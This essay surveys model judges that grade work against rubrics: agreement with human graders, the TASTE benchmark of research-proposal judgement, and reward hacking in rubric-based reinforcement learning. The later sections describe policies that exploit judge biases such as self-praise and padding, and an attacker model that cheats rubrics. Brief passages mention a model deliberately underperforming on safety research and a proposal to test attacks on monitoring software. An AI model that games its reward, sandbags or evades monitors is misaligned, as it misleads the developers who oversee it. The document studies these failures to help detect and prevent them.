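On ResearchRubrics, the best judge reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails) of 0.76 against human grades. Disagreement was proportionally most common on criteria about citations and about combining sources, and it was less common on criteria that the writers had marked as essential than on optional ones.

The best results come from RuVerBench, a test of model judges introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). It has 2,458 criteria, of which 1,615 apply to research reports and 843 to the transcripts of coding agents. Two groups of people labelled every criterion independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81). The researchers then settled the disagreements.

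Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that it passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Random verdicts would score 50%. The best judges did about as well as the human annotators.

| Material | Average length | Best judge | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 94.5% |
| Coding transcripts | 49,400 tokens | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

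Cleaner criteria probably contributed to this at least as much as better models did. RuVerBench takes some of its criteria from ResearchRubrics, and even a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 88.1% on the reports. Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify and checked the labels more than once, so an evaluator with a hastily written rubric shouldn't expect to reach 94.7%.

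In most of the remaining errors, a judge either accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. In one example, a coding agent had secret instructions not to reveal passwords or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule. The judge still passed the agent on the criterion of keeping its instructions confidential, apparently because refusing was correct.

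Model judges have more trouble with software that someone has to use. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of web pages, each pair built for the same request, and asked judges which page was better or whether they tied. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, matched the expert verdict on 70.3% of the pairs, while human graters matched it on 84.6%. The model judges were often too literal. For example, one page needed a row for rating a "Demonstration" and had an equivalent one labelled "Presentation". People accepted it, but the model judges did not, although they had been instructed to accept equivalents.

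They also struggled to tell whether a feature worked. In a separate set of 502 checks, GPT-4.1 read the code and recognised 90% of the features that worked, but 28% of the features it passed did not work. An agent that clicked through the pages was wrong on 18% of its passes, but it missed 30% of the working features, often because it failed to operate the page. Each was right 75.1% of the time. PaperBench's judge has the same weakness, as its low F1 on code leaves shows. Running the submission first and giving the judge the log, as OpenAI did for the other leaves, looks better than relying on either kind of judge alone.

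### Pass or fail, or partial credit

PaperBench's leaves allow no partial credit. Sharma and colleagues compared pass-or-fail grading with a three-way scale that added "partially satisfied". The three-way scale lowered agreement with people from a macro F1 of 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad.

Part of that fall is expected, because random grades would score about 0.50 with two equally common options but only 0.33 with three. Measured from those baselines, the judges closed nearly half of the gap to perfect agreement with two options and about a third with three. Binary grading still does better, but its lead is smaller than in the raw scores. The three agents ranked in the same order under both schemes.

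Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for a tree of binary criteria when judges scored one web page at a time. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 65.0% of pairs using the tree, compared with 60.9% using five-point scales. Comparing the two pages directly, as GDPval's automated grader does, worked better still but introduced a bias towards the second page. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on about a sixth of the pairs, nearly always in favour of whichever page came second.

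A finer scale is sometimes reasonable. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade chatbot conversations on several criteria. On criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched the reference grade exactly only 38–58% of the time but came within one level 85–93% of the time. That may be good enough for an average over many conversations, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a single answer passes.

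The wording of the criteria can matter more than the scale. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement by one to three points, while having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria cut agreement from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to chance. The human graders presumably used the original wording, so some of that drop may reflect a change in what the criteria required. However, models can write usable rubrics from scratch. In the WebDevJudge study, human graders agreed on 65% of pairs without a rubric, 92% with a human-written rubric and 90% with a model-written one.

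### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric

PaperBench's judge costs $66 mainly because it grades each leaf in a separate call. OpenAI tried merging everything below the third level of the tree, so that the judge gave each merged branch a score between 0 and 1. On one submission this cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the result, but the researchers saw it work badly on others.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends giving the judge the whole rubric at once. The report tested five methods on four sets of work that experts had already scored, and measured the average difference between the judge's score and the experts' as a percentage of the scale. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

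| Work graded | Whole rubric in one call | Rubric split up | How they split it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | Smaller criteria written by a model |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | Smaller criteria written by a model |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% | One call per item |
| Transcripts of agents ordering DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | One call per item |

The gap is largest on harmful requests, but the criteria changed there too, so it doesn't show that separate calls are worse. The biology answers are a fairer test because experts had written the items. There the difference is well within the margin of error, and splitting the rubric helped the weaker judges, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

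In RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues found the reverse with coding transcripts. When they put four or five criteria into a single call, every judge they tested got worse, often by more than ten points. On research reports, batching made little difference. Long transcripts with scattered evidence may not explain the drop, because a single call worked better on RAND's DNA transcripts, which could also run to tens of thousands of tokens. It may matter more that RAND's judge had to give one overall score for how far the agent got, while RuVerBench's had to get every criterion right. PaperBench needs a grade for every leaf, so the RuVerBench result is more relevant to it.

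RAND also compared its best judge with groups of three non-experts. The judge was slightly closer to the experts on essays, and the difference on biology was not statistically significant. The judge cost less than a thousandth as much as the groups. These results support replacing untrained graders with a model judge, but not replacing experts.

### Several votes

Having the same judge vote several times can remove random mistakes. On RuVerBench, most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes don't correct errors that a judge makes every time, and they do little for a judge that rarely changes its verdict. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

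Combining different models should help more, because they tend to make different mistakes. On RuVerBench, the error sets of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on transcripts. As a rough guide, if each judge is wrong 10% of the time and any two share 16% of their combined errors, a majority vote of three would be wrong between 3% and 8% of the time, depending on how often all three fail together. Peng and colleagues did not test such a panel.

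Rao and Callison-Burch tested a panel of model judges and found that it did worse than one of its members alone. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference grade on 60.4% of decisions, but a panel that added GPT-5.4-nano and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B matched it on only 57.1%. A panel probably needs members of similar ability. No single prompt suits every judge, either. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on RuVerBench's coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so PaperBench's instruction to be strict might improve one judge's grading but worsen its replacement's.

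The choice of judge can also change the final scores substantially. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same research reports against the same expert-written rubrics. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the criteria (kappa 0.53), and both ranked the three research agents in the same order. But OpenAI's agent scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. Rubric scores from different judges therefore shouldn't go on the same leaderboard, even when the tasks and criteria are identical.

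## Judging research ideas, where experts themselves disagree

OpenAI could check PaperBench's judge because most of the criteria have a definite answer, such as whether a script ran. A research proposal has nothing to run, and finding out whether the idea was any good may take months of work, which sometimes still doesn't settle it. An evaluator testing whether a model can pick out good proposals therefore has to compare its choices with those of experts, who often disagree.

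### How ten researchers labelled 92 pairs

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) present a benchmark, built at Anthropic, that tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They think people may have to automate this research if AI research in general speeds up. Each item is a pair of proposals, and the model has to say which one an experienced safety researcher preferred.

They began with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response. After several rounds of selection, 45 questions remained, with three short proposals for each. One proposal is to test whether a model gets better at attacking the software that monitors it after reading transcripts of its own earlier runs.

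Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored the proposals for each question. They worked alone first, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The two pairs never discussed the question with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's scores against the other's.

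Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. (GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time.) Recordings of the discussions show some of the reasons. Of 129 disagreements, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work, and a conversation can fix both. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what matters in a project. Claude Fable 5, one of the models that TASTE tests, classified the disagreements.

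Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest preferences. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

| Preferences included | Agreement with researchers from the other pair | What a perfect judge would score |
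|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

The last column uses the same calculation as for GDPval's experts. It assumes that one proposal in each pair really is better and that experts pick the wrong one at random and equally often. Even a perfect judge would have had a mediocre score on the unfiltered preferences. But the filtering also removed the close calls, which are probably much of the real work in choosing projects.

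The discussions seem to have helped more than pooling opinions would have. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged the partners' original scores, agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for strongly confident researchers working alone.

The 77% is a rough estimate. Most of the 92 pairs compare proposals for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so the check combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. Removing the surplus pairs at random, instead of by their fixed rule, would have given a figure between 70% and 82%.

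### What 92 pairs can show

The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of 92. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 is roughly two standard errors above chance. Coin tosses would do at least this well about 4% of the time.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Baig and colleagues reported the best of 19 results. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, at least one would have reached 60% about half the time. Real models share some of their mistakes, which makes it less likely that any would reach 60% by chance. The models' scores run from 41% to 60%, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with the 50% and 5.2 points expected from independent guessing.

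Fable 5's score also rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But both tests used the same pairs, and small changes in the instructions moved other models' scores just as far. The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, rose from 56% to 62%.

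Even the 5-point standard error is too small, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. In the extreme case, a model would pick each of these four in all ten of its pairs or in none. The standard error for guessing would then be about 12 points, and 60% would be less than one standard error above chance.

On the full set, the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported than the gap between Fable 5 and chance. Fable 5 and the researchers differ by 17 points, with a standard error of about 7 if the pairs were independent. On the 52 pairs without the four common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap smaller than its standard error.

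### Scoring below chance

Seven of the 19 models scored below 50% on TASTE. The three versions of GPT-5.6 got 48% each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 41%.

These scores could easily be noise. If 19 models guessed at random, the lowest would typically score about 40%. A model has to score below about 40% to be two standard errors under chance, and the threshold is lower still because some proposals appear in more than one pair. A model that consistently rejected one popular proposal could get ten pairs wrong, which would lower its score by 11 points.

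A score that stayed below chance on fresh pairs would be more interesting than one at chance, since guessing alone would give 50%. The model's choices would have to be related to something the researchers care about, but in the opposite direction, so reversing its verdicts would make it a useful judge.

TASTE contains a likely case of this. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same question, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these when they could see the question. Fable 5 scored 31% on them, compared with 69% on pairs from different questions. Researchers and models both had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so in their explanations. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the explanations and the effect of hiding the question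 both suggest a real bias.

The models also seem to weigh a proposal's qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important and which was newer. The models mostly preferred the proposal they had called more important, but their answers about importance had little to do with the researchers' choices. Their answers about novelty matched the researchers' choices moderately well (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51), so the models could often recognise a quality that the researchers rewarded, but it hardly affected their own choices.

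Deliberate underperformance is another possibility, since OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, held back on safety research. But if a model stopped trying, its score would move towards 50%. To score reliably lower, it would have to work out the right answer and choose the other one, and these results can be explained without assuming that.

### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR has faced the same difficulty in testing how well models can do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on tasks that are hard to score as well as on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the hard-to-score tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which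 METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

On the first task, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design only has to be competent to meet the bar, but METR's staff want more than that before they will use one. Newsroom America doesn't give the number of raters, how often they agreed, or whether they knew that a model had written the designs, so it's hard to tell how large the improvement was.

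The raters all work for METR, but this may not matter much here. If the question is whether METR could use an evaluation, its staff are the right people to ask. It would matter if someone took their scores as a measure of research judgement in general.

Philosophical arguments are harder to grade, because showing that models did worse than people requires a standard for judging both. That standard is presumably other people's scores, and TASTE's first-round 53% suggests how weak it can be. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

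### Poor judgement or poor labels

The TASTE results could mean either that the models lack research judgement or that the labels are too noisy, or too dependent on local taste, to count as ground truth.

Random errors in the labels can't explain much of the models' low scores. If 87% of the labels are right, a model that scores 60% has picked the better proposal about 64% of the time, so correcting for bad labels raises its score by only 4 points. A more direct check gives a similar result. On the 63 pairs where the majority of the other researchers' scores supported the label, Fable 5 scored 64% and Kimi K3 57%. If the models were good judges and bad labels were lowering their scores, they should have done much better on those pairs.

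A bias shared by the researchers is harder to rule out, because it would make them agree with each other. All ten came through two organisations, the research centre Constellation and the MATS fellowship. Two of them supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and one of those two supplied 38, so a model has to predict the judgments of a very small group to score well on TASTE.

Some models may score higher by learning a researcher's habits, which needn't mean they judge research better. Kimi K3 rose to 66%, above Fable 5's headline score, when it was given the rubric and examples of the researchers' past feedback. Models that saw examples often looked for personal habits, such as which techniques a researcher liked. In one explanation, a model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3".

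The researchers may also have had too little time to judge the proposals. For every 15 proposals, they had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that this is too short to form a considered opinion, and that Fable 5 was similarly constrained, with few tokens and no web search. If the reader is right, TASTE compares first impressions.

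An informal trial from December 2025 suggests that one group's favourite proposals may be a poor guide to another's. The TASTE team generated 40 proposals with a language model, chose the two they liked best, and entered them in the real selection for the Fellows Program without saying where they came from. The two proposals ranked 37th and last out of 74.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on work by a team at Princeton and others, describes a test with far better-informed reviewers. Researchers with two unpublished papers wrote down the main research questions from those papers, and agents got six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had dropped those directions early based on poor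 or synthetic data. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

That looks like bad judgement, and the transcripts support this conclusion independently of the reviewers' taste. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. So far, the first reading seems more accurate for choices as clear as TASTE's. For close calls between proposals, no label is good enough to judge a model by.

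### Checking the experts against outcomes

The projects' later results could show which reading is right. If the projects that researchers preferred turned out better than the rest and those the models preferred did not, the models would lack some real skill at judging ideas. If the researchers' favourites did no better than the rest, TASTE's labels would record little more than the researchers' preferences.

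*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) tried one outcome measure, how quickly a paper gathers citations. Models compared paper summaries in pairs and were poor at predicting which paper would gain citations faster. The team suspects that the measure itself is flawed. Citations also depend on fame and fashion, and they exist only for projects that somebody carried out, so they can't show what the rejected ideas would have produced.

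A better test would run the projects, including the ones nobody liked. This is imaginable for TASTE because it has only 50 proposals. The fellowship allows each project one or two researchers for four months and $15,000 a month for computing, so running them all would take up to $3 million in computing and 33 years of researchers' time. The roughly 37 pairs on which Fable 5 and the labels differ would be the most informative, because the outcomes can favour one over the other only where they disagree. Somebody would still have to decide which results mattered more, ideally without knowing who had preferred which project, but they would be judging findings instead of predictions. For the 23% of disagreements that came from different empirical expectations, a pilot experiment might be enough.

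A much cheaper first step would be to have safety researchers from other institutions label the same 92 pairs. If they matched the existing labels about 77% of the time, local taste would be a poor explanation for the models' scores. If they matched only slightly more than half, we could infer very little about a model's judgement from its 60% score.

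## Training a model against a rubric judge

In rubric-based reinforcement learning (RL), a model judge scores each answer against a rubric, and that score is the reward. Developers use this method for work that no program can check, such as medical advice or explanations of a research field. In several 2026 experiments that ran for hundreds of training steps, the score often kept rising after the answers had stopped improving.

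### From a rubric to an update

At each training step, the policy (the model in training) writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16. A judge reads each answer and decides which of the rubric's criteria it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights).

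The training algorithm, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure medicine. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for suggesting the user ask a pharmacist or doctor, and 2 for not giving a wrong dose.

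| Answer | Explains the risk (5) | Suggests a pharmacist (3) | Avoids a wrong dose (2) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the judge wrongly credits C with explaining the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.45 | +0.87 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 | +0.29 | −0.17 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | −0.48 | +0.87 |
| D | No | Yes | No | 0.3 | −1.26 | −1.57 |

After one wrong verdict on C, the update also makes the policy less likely to give answers like B, even though B explains the risk.

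### Why training finds the judge's biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is the effect of anything that sways the judge without making the answer better, such as length or a confident tone. Noise is random variation in the grading. By one definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while average quality stays the same or falls.

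Training can raise the bias because the algorithm sees only the total. An idealised update multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η × score), where η is a small step size. One such step changes the averages by roughly

change in quality = η × (variance of quality + covariance of quality and bias)

change in bias = η × (variance of bias + covariance of quality and bias).

The variances measure how much the policy's current answers to a prompt differ. Noise drops out because it is unrelated to the answers' content.

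Early in training, the answers differ a lot in quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, bias has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are unrelated. The variances are then 100 and 25, so quality rises four times as fast as bias. Later, most answers are about as good as the policy can manage. If the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 2 while that of bias is still 5, the variances are 4 and 25, and bias rises about six times as fast as quality.

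Quality can also fall. Suppose that longer answers score higher with the judge but contain more mistakes, so that the covariance is −6. Quality then changes by 4 − 6 = −2 and bias by 25 − 6 = 19 (both multiplied by η). The total still goes up, so the reward curve doesn't show the drop in quality.

GRPO probably amplifies a judge's small biases because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 16 answers are otherwise tied, even a tiny bonus for flattery determines the whole update.

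### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a judge one known bias at a time. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded answers against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a particular feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either instruction following or health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. They measured quality by the score without the bonus.

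The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The table gives the step at which hacking began and, in brackets, an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 (1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
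| Warm closing phrases | No hacking | Step 68 (1.02) |
| A three-part format | Step 301 (0.86) | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |

Within each kind of task, hacking began sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Six runs are few, but this pattern matches the covariance term's prediction. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads with them, while one that accompanies bad answers must first overcome their lower scores. In the two settings without hacking, Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever produced the feature, which would have left training little to reinforce.

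Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. It was often a closing remark that the answer met all of the user's requirements. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus and fell to 36.1 with it.

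Using a different model judge didn't always expose the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues think the model's new habits may have raised its score with that judge too.

These runs show how a policy finds and exploits a bias, but they can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the biases and made the bonus large. The "clean" and biased scores come from the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, so any bias it already had stays hidden.

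### When the judge gives credit wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors that judges make on their own. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The judge was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they compared both judges with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when the majority did not on 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B did so on about 5% of criteria in both fields.

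The three frontier models then served as a gold judge, a stronger grader that never supplies the reward and is used to check whether a rising training score reflects better work. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept climbing, but the gold judge's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. They measured the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three frontier models rejected.

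| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise in the share of wrong new credits with GPT-4o-mini could have happened without new exploitation, because random changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the new credits once real improvements become rarer. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also declined on HealthBench, which used a different judge and different rubrics. Its score peaked at 29.3% and fell to 27.7%, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better, as their share of wrong new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

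The judges made three kinds of mistakes. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had implied or left out, and in 29% the answer was on topic but didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies seem to have produced more and more of the kinds of answers that the judges already misread, rather than new kinds.

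The gold judge makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts. The three frontier models scored a macro F1 of 79–81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75–76. The panel is therefore a credible check on GPT-4o-mini, but these scores are no reason to trust any one of its members over GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15–28% that the panel rejected under GPT-OSS-120B may have been correct.

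Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated it on benchmarks outside the training data, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On hard HealthBench questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A gold judge that was too strict by a constant amount couldn't produce this pattern, because it would lower every score equally. Late in training, the answers also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

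### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the original model with the one trained on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

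| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. A policy that adds ten facts gains credit for those on the rubric and loses almost nothing for those that are false. The link between the weights and the length is only a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance the weights and train again.

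The judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. These instructions favour the original model, so the 78.4% partly reflects them. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, though model judges measured that too.

A gold judge that applies the same rubric as the training judge can therefore catch the training judge's errors but not the rubric's omissions. Even a different rubric may miss them. Training raised the same model's score on HealthBench's own rubrics from 21% to nearly 32%, but judges rating its HealthBench answers without those rubrics put the original model slightly ahead overall.

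### Hiding the rubric does not hide the reward

Unlike an agent taking PaperBench, a policy in training can learn an unseen rubric's criteria from the scores its answers receive. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the rubric to the judge and only the user's question to the policy. But five passes through the medical prompts, with 16 answers per prompt on each pass, produced about a million scored answers. If answers that recommend seeing a doctor tend to score higher than other answers to the same prompt, the updates make that recommendation more common, without the policy having to infer that a criterion rewards it.

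Mahmoud and colleagues measured this. At regular intervals, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions, collected its answers, and calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. The answers became more likely during training, even on test prompts whose rubrics had never supplied any reward, so the policy was coming to write as if it had read the rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this likelihood stopped rising or fell partway through training while the reward kept rising, presumably because the policy was by then gaining more from the judge's mistakes than from meeting the criteria.

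Wang and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of a policy learning a judge's weakness on its own. The policy found a bonus in six of eight settings without being told that one existed.

Hiding the rubric text from the model still gives some protection. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the gold judge when it was shown the rubrics, but training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge never raised its score above 0.38 without them. A policy trained on scores alone mostly learns what many rubrics have in common. Safety disclaimers suit almost any medical question, and in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 26% to 60%. The share rose only from 21% to 34% for criteria that required a specific factual statement, such as a fact about blood plasma in pregnancy, which suits very few questions.

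Withholding the rubric from the policy works best for criteria that apply to one prompt, and worst for generic criteria and the judge's own biases. Exploiting these also earns the policy the most reward, because they affect its score on every prompt. Developers have good reason to withhold a rubric during training, but they should choose the rubric and the judge as if the policy could probe both.

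### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to reduce the reward a model gets from generic tricks. Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A tidy template that satisfies "well organised" gets no reward for doing so on steps that leave out that criterion. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

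These are the gold judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The gains hold under the gold judge, but dropout only slows the decline. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points with the full rubric. Ordinary training, stopped at its peak, would have scored higher than the later average of either dropout run.

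Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Another way to find that point is to use a gold judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini but only has to grade occasional samples. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the best stopping point without any judge, by measuring how closely the policy writes as if it had seen the rubric. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers to find where hacking starts, without access to the clean score. Its estimate was within 20 steps on average, but 82 steps off in one of the six runs.

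Dropping similar criteria together improved the gold score further, since a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% against 28.2% on medicine). This fits the argument about variance, because the policy may be learning to game those criteria. The results come from one run per setting, and dropping half the medical criteria didn't help the smallest model.

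### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout doesn't change the rubric's text, so it can't add a missing criterion. Developers can look for omissions before training by trying to cheat the rubric themselves. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a stress test for rubrics that language models write. Each of its 169 tasks demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, and an honest answer has to say so.

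For each task, a model writes a rubric from the request and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 acts as an attacker, reading the rubric and writing an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 then grades that answer and an honest one. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and makes claims that the evidence rules out. A separate call to Opus 5 checks for such claims using a list of permitted and prohibited claims.

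One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant the drug could not work. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

On the main set of 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to follow the list of permitted claims never failed on those 45 tasks, so good rubrics for them are possible. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced Opus 5's failure rate from 36% to 22%, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

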